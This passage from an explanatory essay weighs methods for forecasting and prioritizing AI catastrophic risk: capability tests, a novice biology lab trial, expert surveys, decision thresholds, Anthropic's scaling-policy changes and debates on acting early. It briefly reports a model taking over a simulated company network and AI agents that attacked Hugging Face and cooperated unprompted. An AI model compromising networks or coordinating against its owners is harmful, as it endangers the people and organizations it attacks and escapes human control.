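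The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold on real networks, because the simulated company had no staff watching for intruders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The test is good evidence that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a bank's.

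#### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Language models do well on written biology tests, which has led people to worry that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Answering questions is different from doing lab work, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in early 2026 by the research group Active Site, reports a randomized trial of whether language models help novices in the lab.

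The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet with or without language models. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

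| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row is the main result, and it shows no benefit. But the percentages represent only about four people who finished in one group and five in the other. A standard approximation puts the ratio of the two completion rates between 0.2 and 2.8, so the trial could easily have missed a near-tripling of the completion rate.

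Participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have been a slight hindrance or a large help. "No significant difference" is a poor summary for anyone deciding about safety, because the interval still includes a harmful effect of the size people worry about.

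The trial's results also become less relevant as models improve. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested the much stronger models of 2026. Careful experiments on people take so long that developers have usually replaced the models by the time the results are available.

#### One link of the argument

Suppose a forecaster wants the yearly chance that an amateur group causes mass deaths with a virus made with AI's help. These invented numbers give each step's probability if the earlier ones happen:

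| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A group tries | 10% |
| It gets materials without being caught | 30% |
| It succeeds in the laboratory | 5% |
| The virus causes mass deaths | 20% |
| **All four** | **0.03%** |

The trial applies to the third step. Multiplying that step by 1.4 raises the total to 0.042 percent, and the ends of the interval give totals of 0.022 and 0.079 percent. This is better than guessing, but no trial measured the first step, the chance that a group tries. If that chance is anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, the total runs from 0.003 to 0.09 percent, a much wider range. A test of ability can't narrow that range, so a forecaster will probably look at past terrorist groups instead, which is an argument from analogy.

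A test can underestimate or overestimate what an AI system can do. A system may do badly because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. It may also do well because the test left out real-world obstacles. Both errors come from treating the test as if it were the real situation, so a forecaster should check how alike the two are as carefully as they would check an analogy between AI and the atom bomb. Testers, unlike someone comparing AI to the bomb, can often improve the likeness, for example by adding defenders to a network and running the test again.

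### Which method fits which question

A forecaster will often need several of these methods, because the ones that events can correct soonest tend to answer the narrowest questions.

| Method | Question it can answer | How quickly events can prove it wrong | Where an analogy is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | How long a task will AI be able to do by a given date, if the trend continues? | Months, while the tests remain hard enough | Treating test tasks like real work, and judging what people will do with the ability |
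| Mechanism model | When will AI reach a milestone, and which causes matter most? | Months for its early predictions, years for the milestone | Setting quantities nobody has measured, such as how governments will react |
| Panel | How likely do informed people think a disaster is? | A few years for short questions; too late to help for extinction | In the panelists' own reasoning, and sometimes in the answer categories |
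| Direct test | Can this system, or a person using it, do this dangerous thing under these conditions? | Days or weeks for software; months for laboratory trials | Treating the test like a real attack, and estimating who would attempt one |

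## Deciding which risks deserve attention

None of these methods gives a trustworthy probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but people choosing what to work on often don't need one. They only need to know which option is better, and a wide range of probabilities may lead to the same answer.

Suppose risk A has a probability of 0.1 to 10 percent and would do 1,000 units of harm, while risk B has a probability of 5 to 15 percent and would do 50 units. The expected loss, which is probability times harm, is 1 to 100 units for A and 2.5 to 7.5 for B. If the same effort would remove a tenth of either risk, working on the one with the larger expected loss prevents more harm. B's expected loss is at most 7.5 units, so A comes first if its probability exceeds 0.75 percent.

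That figure is a *decision threshold*, the probability at which the better choice changes. A's probability is uncertain by a factor of 100, but this choice depends only on whether it is above or below 0.75 percent. Two forecasters who put it at 2 and 8 percent can agree to work on A without settling their disagreement. Superforecasters and AI experts gave median estimates of 0.4 and 3 percent for extinction from AI. They would agree on any choice with a threshold of 0.1 percent, but not on one with a threshold of 1 percent.

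The threshold also depends on how much of each risk the effort would remove. If it would remove a tenth of B but only a hundredth of A, the threshold rises to 7.5 percent, near the top of A's range. Arguments about AI risk are mostly about probability, but a tenfold error in how much of a risk can be removed affects the choice as much as a tenfold error in its probability.

A forecaster who is unsure of A's probability should compare its average value, not its most likely value, with the threshold. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to a theory under which A's probability is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance to a rival theory under which it is 10 percent. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.09 percent. A therefore comes first, even though the forecaster thinks the theory under which its probability is negligible is probably right.

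### When more information is worth having

Research on a risk helps with this kind of choice only if it could change the decision. Suppose B has a probability of 10 percent, so its expected loss is 5, and a study could reveal whether A's probability is 4 percent or 0.2 percent. The next table shows how much harm the effort would prevent with and without the study.

| Chance that A's probability is 4% | Choice without the study | Harm prevented without it | Harm prevented with it | Gain |
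|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | 2.48 | 2.60 | 5% |
| 5% | B | 0.50 | 0.68 | 35% |

In the first row, the forecaster would work on A anyway, and a mistake would do little harm. In the second row, the study will probably confirm the choice of B, but it has a small chance of revealing a much larger risk. The forecaster in the second row is more confident about A's probability but has more to gain from checking it.

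Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true probability might be zero and research could determine whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning the risk that an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions.

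This label is a good reason to do research, but not to give the risk less weight in the meantime. A 2 percent chance of an asteroid impact would have justified preparations if no further measurements had been possible. Astronomers could reasonably wait because they had seven years and knew which measurements would show whether the asteroid would hit. Nobody knows of an equally decisive measurement for AI.

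Finding questions that would change people's minds is also hard. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to study why they disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, a new test result may change each side's estimate without moving either across its threshold.

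### Ranking by scale, tractability and neglectedness

People with many risks to compare often score them. A method popular among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, multiplies three quantities:

harm prevented by an extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the expected loss from the risk. Tractability is the share of it that doubling the present effort would remove. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more dollar increases that effort. In this invented example, the extra money is $1 million:

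| | Scale | Tractability | Present spending | Increase from $1 million | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk C | 20 | 5% | $10 million | 10% | 0.1 |
| Risk D | 20 | 20% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.004 |

D is four times as tractable as C, but C gets 25 times as much benefit from the money because so few people are working on it.

Neglectedness can mislead, though. A problem may attract little money because competent people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Its tractability is then probably lower than it looks. Errors also compound here, as they do in a chain of analogies. If each of the three quantities is typically off by a factor of 3, their product is typically off by a factor of between 7 and 27, depending on how far the errors go in the same direction. Even C's lead of 25 isn't quite safe, and a lead of two or three means very little.

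*Expert Survey* (2025) ranks areas of research on AI safety and security using only importance and tractability. Specialists rated each on a five-point scale, and the product of the two ratings is the area's "promise". Forecasting what AI will be able to do came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests of dangerous abilities. But few people rated each area. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70 from nine raters, and tests of hacking ability scored 19.13 from four. If one of those four had rated tractability a point higher, hacking tests would have scored 20.25 and ranked above monitoring.

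### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports a much larger ranking. It is based on a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

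The study covered 24 risks, and each expert judged the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming organizations and governments add no new protections, and then assuming they add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

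The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new protections are introduced. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with misalignment.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new protections | With them | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
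| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 3–8 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |

The order within the top five risks means little. Their average severity ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the intervals around their probabilities overlap. The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that most concerned them.

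The probabilities probably shouldn't be taken at face value. Many of the experts had chosen to work on these risks, and some had volunteered for the study. The threshold for a catastrophe is also much easier to reach in dollars than in deaths, since Hurricane Katrina alone did over $100 billion of damage. After Slattery (2026) announced the results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the answers would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI might only have become associated with the risks without increasing them. This matters for inequality or environmental harm, which would do a great deal of damage even without AI.

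The last column is more useful for setting priorities because it estimates how much action could reduce each risk. By that measure, competition between developers or states moves from fourth place to a tie for first. But Saeri and colleagues left the protections vague, so experts may have imagined different ones, and a risk that starts higher also has more room to fall. They also didn't ask what the protections would cost. The study is therefore a better guide to which risks specialists fear than to how money should be spent.

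### Choosing actions that work in several futures

*Robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed, starts with a list of possible actions instead of a forecast. Analysts calculate how each action would do in many different futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then try to improve it so that it does acceptably in as many futures as possible.

One way to compare actions is by *regret*, the difference between an action's result and the best result anyone could have had in that future. These losses are invented:

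| Action | AI spreads slowly | Criminals misuse AI widely | Developers lose control of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Strengthen society's defences | 5 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Restrict the most capable systems | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Strengthen defences, and restrict if tests show danger | 8 | 22 | 50 | 10 |

The combined plan is close to the best in every column, though it is the best in none. Finding it didn't require estimating the probability of each future.

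However, someone had to decide which futures to include. Without the loss-of-control column, strengthening defences alone would have the smallest regret, 5 compared with 8 for the combined plan. Adding a future in which AI regulation starts a war would count against restrictions. Including every conceivable future would make the method useless, so analysts still have to judge roughly which ones are probable enough to matter. The last row also assumes that tests will reveal the danger in time.

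### Commitments that depend on what AI can do

Several AI companies have made plans in which a measured ability triggers a safeguard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures each would require. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put those measures in place in time. The advantage of such a commitment is that nobody needs to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive.

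Anthropic substantially changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, is built around industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and risk reports. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, the reports appear every three to six months and describe what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what the company is doing about it. Outside experts review them under certain conditions. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July, has the same main parts.

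Anthropic's new policy weakens its promise to pause development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic had given the impression that it was committed to pausing whatever others did. He also says that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work.

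The argument for the change is reasonable, since one company's pause removes only a small share of the risk if its rivals carry on. But if every company makes its pause depend on its rivals, none may ever pause. Outsiders can use a published report to criticize a decision, but with a fixed commitment they know in advance what the decision should be.

Measurement is a problem for both versions. AiNews reports that Anthropic acknowledges growing uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, particularly in biology. If a rule had required action once a model gave novices "significant" help, the 2025 laboratory trial would have been too imprecise to determine whether to act.

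The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to build the safeguards. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, that the length of task it can do doubles every four months, and that the safeguards take a year to build. The company must start building them when AI can do two-hour tasks, three doublings earlier. If its tests might understate AI's ability by half, it must start when they show one hour. The safeguards will look like a waste of money at that point because the system will still look harmless.

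### Acting early or waiting

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Robin Hanson argues that knowing in detail how systems do concrete tasks has usually been the key to controlling them, and that early work on AI control lacks that detail. He would rather invest the money for such work now and spend the larger sum on analysis later.

Hanson also thinks ordinary institutions can handle most of the danger in the meantime. Competition limits what an employer or an army can do to people, and AI systems will have AI competitors. Owners already know how to deal with managers who stop obeying them. A firm whose AI might crash a car or a plane can carry liability insurance that covers the victims' losses. He doesn't mind small groups exploring improbable disasters, but he objects when most people who care about the distant future make a sudden takeover their main scenario. He questions whether early work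 on control is especially valuable if AI won't advance in a sudden leap.

#### The case for early action

Early action can be worthwhile without a leap if preparing takes longer than the warning allows. Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent probability and would do 1,000 units of harm. Preparations cost 10 units, take five years and would halve the harm. Starting now saves 25 units on average, for a net benefit of 15. Waiting for a clear warning is cheaper, because people pay only if the disaster is coming, but a short warning leaves the preparations unfinished. Assume that two years of preparation gives two-fifths of the protection:

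| Length of warning | Net benefit of waiting | Net benefit of starting now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24.5 | 15 |
| 3 years | 14.5 | 15 |
| 2 years | 9.5 | 15 |

Hanson is right to wait if the warning will be longer than about three years. With a two-year warning, starting now is better if the probability exceeds about 3.2 percent. Early action is therefore justified only if the probability is fairly high and the warning is short, unless the harm is much greater or the preparations are much cheaper than in this example.

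Preparation is likely to be slow. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that courts usually need evidence of harm, and that legislators usually take up an issue only after it has made headlines and gained organized supporters. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. But in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects transformative advances within two to ten years. So short a timeline would also weaken Hanson's point about investment, because at 5 percent interest, money grows by 165 percent in twenty years but by only 28 percent in five.

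Some harms also can't be undone. Liability insurance depends on a court being able to make the insurer pay afterwards, so it fails if the harm destroys the insurer, the court or the victims' heirs. Hanson's trust in competition would be misplaced if AI systems cooperated against their owners. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI systems can cooperate on a large scale without instructions to do so. They were not commercial rivals, however, so the incident doesn't refute Hanson, who finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system.

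Hanson can answer that early effort may go into the wrong preparations. People who tried to design controls for AI in 2005 would have known nothing about language models. Andrews similarly argues that reacting to evidence makes society less likely to waste resources on insignificant concerns. But Hanson's advice is now partly out of date, because he wanted to wait for concrete systems whose loss of control mattered, and the incidents of 2026 provide some. Even someone who accepted his argument in 2022 now has a good reason to fund research on controlling AI agents, though not detailed plans about machines unlike any that exist.

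#### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection to early action. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI. The first is to find a base rate, but there is no suitable reference class. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by using thousands of observed small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is to trust a forecaster's judgement, but skilled people's judgements about AI differ by a factor of at least 100.

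A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very unlikely risks. One calculation compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with another who is otherwise just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent, and so badly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. If each answered a different set of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of the better forecaster scoring higher. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation still gives about 100,000.

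Another argument is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess that reasonable people can reject isn't enough. This argument applies much more to a ban on releasing AI models than to research funding.

One reply is that a government can't avoid judging how probable a danger is, because ignoring a risk means treating its probability as below some threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that governments must prioritize and that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. A rough estimate is often enough to make the choice. But if reasonable estimates run from 0.01 to 10 percent and the threshold is 1 percent, the estimates can't settle the choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is correct.

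#### Resilience

They favour *resilience* over relying on probabilities. Resilience means improving society's ability to prevent and recover from harm, whatever its source. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents should help however AI develops. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. They point out that when worms spread across the early internet, people defended themselves by improving software and paying researchers to report flaws, not by restricting computers.

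By contrast, they say, restricting AI itself relies on a single point of control. Openly released models are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction gains a few months and then has to become stricter. They accept that even a short delay can help defenders, and that precaution is sometimes justified. They also admit that the internet's early years were painful, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that governments have been slow to invest in resilience because it requires many institutions to work together.

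People who want earlier and stronger action can support nearly all of this. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right, because if AI is unusually powerful, it is more important not to slow down one's own defences. The two sides disagree mainly about harm that leaves nobody to recover. Hospitals can restore their computers after an attack only if the attackers eventually lose. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the same defences would make it harder for a misaligned AI to succeed in the first place.

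But they don't apply their own rule consistently. They want governments to prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be wrong, yet they cautiously recommend encouraging competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation is sensible only if such an AI is improbable or far off, so it depends on a judgement of the kind they consider too unreliable for policy. They do advise governments to be ready to change course, but this again works only if a warning comes early enough.

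### What analogies can still contribute

Every method described here starts with a list of risks or actions, and analogies are a good way to build that list. A past case can suggest a danger that nobody had considered or a response that once worked. It doesn't need to be a close match, because someone will check the suggestion before relying on it. Andrews compares this with medicine, where researchers try a treatment on mice before studying people. He also advises asking those involved for several analogies, since anyone can choose a single one to serve an argument.

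*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that used history in this way. RAND and the Long Run Institute held it in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They practised *backcasting*, which means starting from a desirable future and working out how society could get there.

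The organizers gave two groups different pictures of 2045. In one, an AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly, and robots do most daily tasks. In the other, people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group imagined it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how its world came about, and a journalist interviewed a member of each group as the book's author.

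In the morning, the participants mostly criticized the scenarios, doubting, for example, that robots would make the economy twenty times larger. Over lunch they heard three historical cases, about machines that replaced workers, the booms and crashes that followed inventions such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. Then they revised their stories. In the afternoon they talked more about institutions, including how communities have managed shared resources without a central government and why regulators lack technical experts.

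The workshop produced questions and possible policies, not forecasts. Participants worried that a few companies would come to control essential AI services, and some suggested that governments might eventually regulate these as utilities. They discussed new approaches to monopoly, more public research, and international cooperation.

Lempert and colleagues think the history broadened the discussion, but they didn't formally test this. The groups had already spent the morning on their objections, so they might have become more imaginative after lunch anyway. The organizers suggest comparing workshops with and without historical cases. The choice of cases also influenced the results. People who have just heard about monopolies will think of monopolies, and the organizers deliberately left out disasters and existential risk, so the discussion was unlikely to produce a list of ways people could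 lose control of AI.

Comparing AI to a utility is useful even if the analogy turns out to be wrong, because it helps a policymaker decide what to check. Electricity became a regulated utility partly because it would have been wasteful for rival companies to run separate wires to every house. To find out whether AI services should be regulated the same way, a policymaker can check whether one supplier could serve the whole market much more cheaply than several, and whether customers find it hard to switch. At present several companies sell AI systems of similar ability, which counts against treating AI as a utility.
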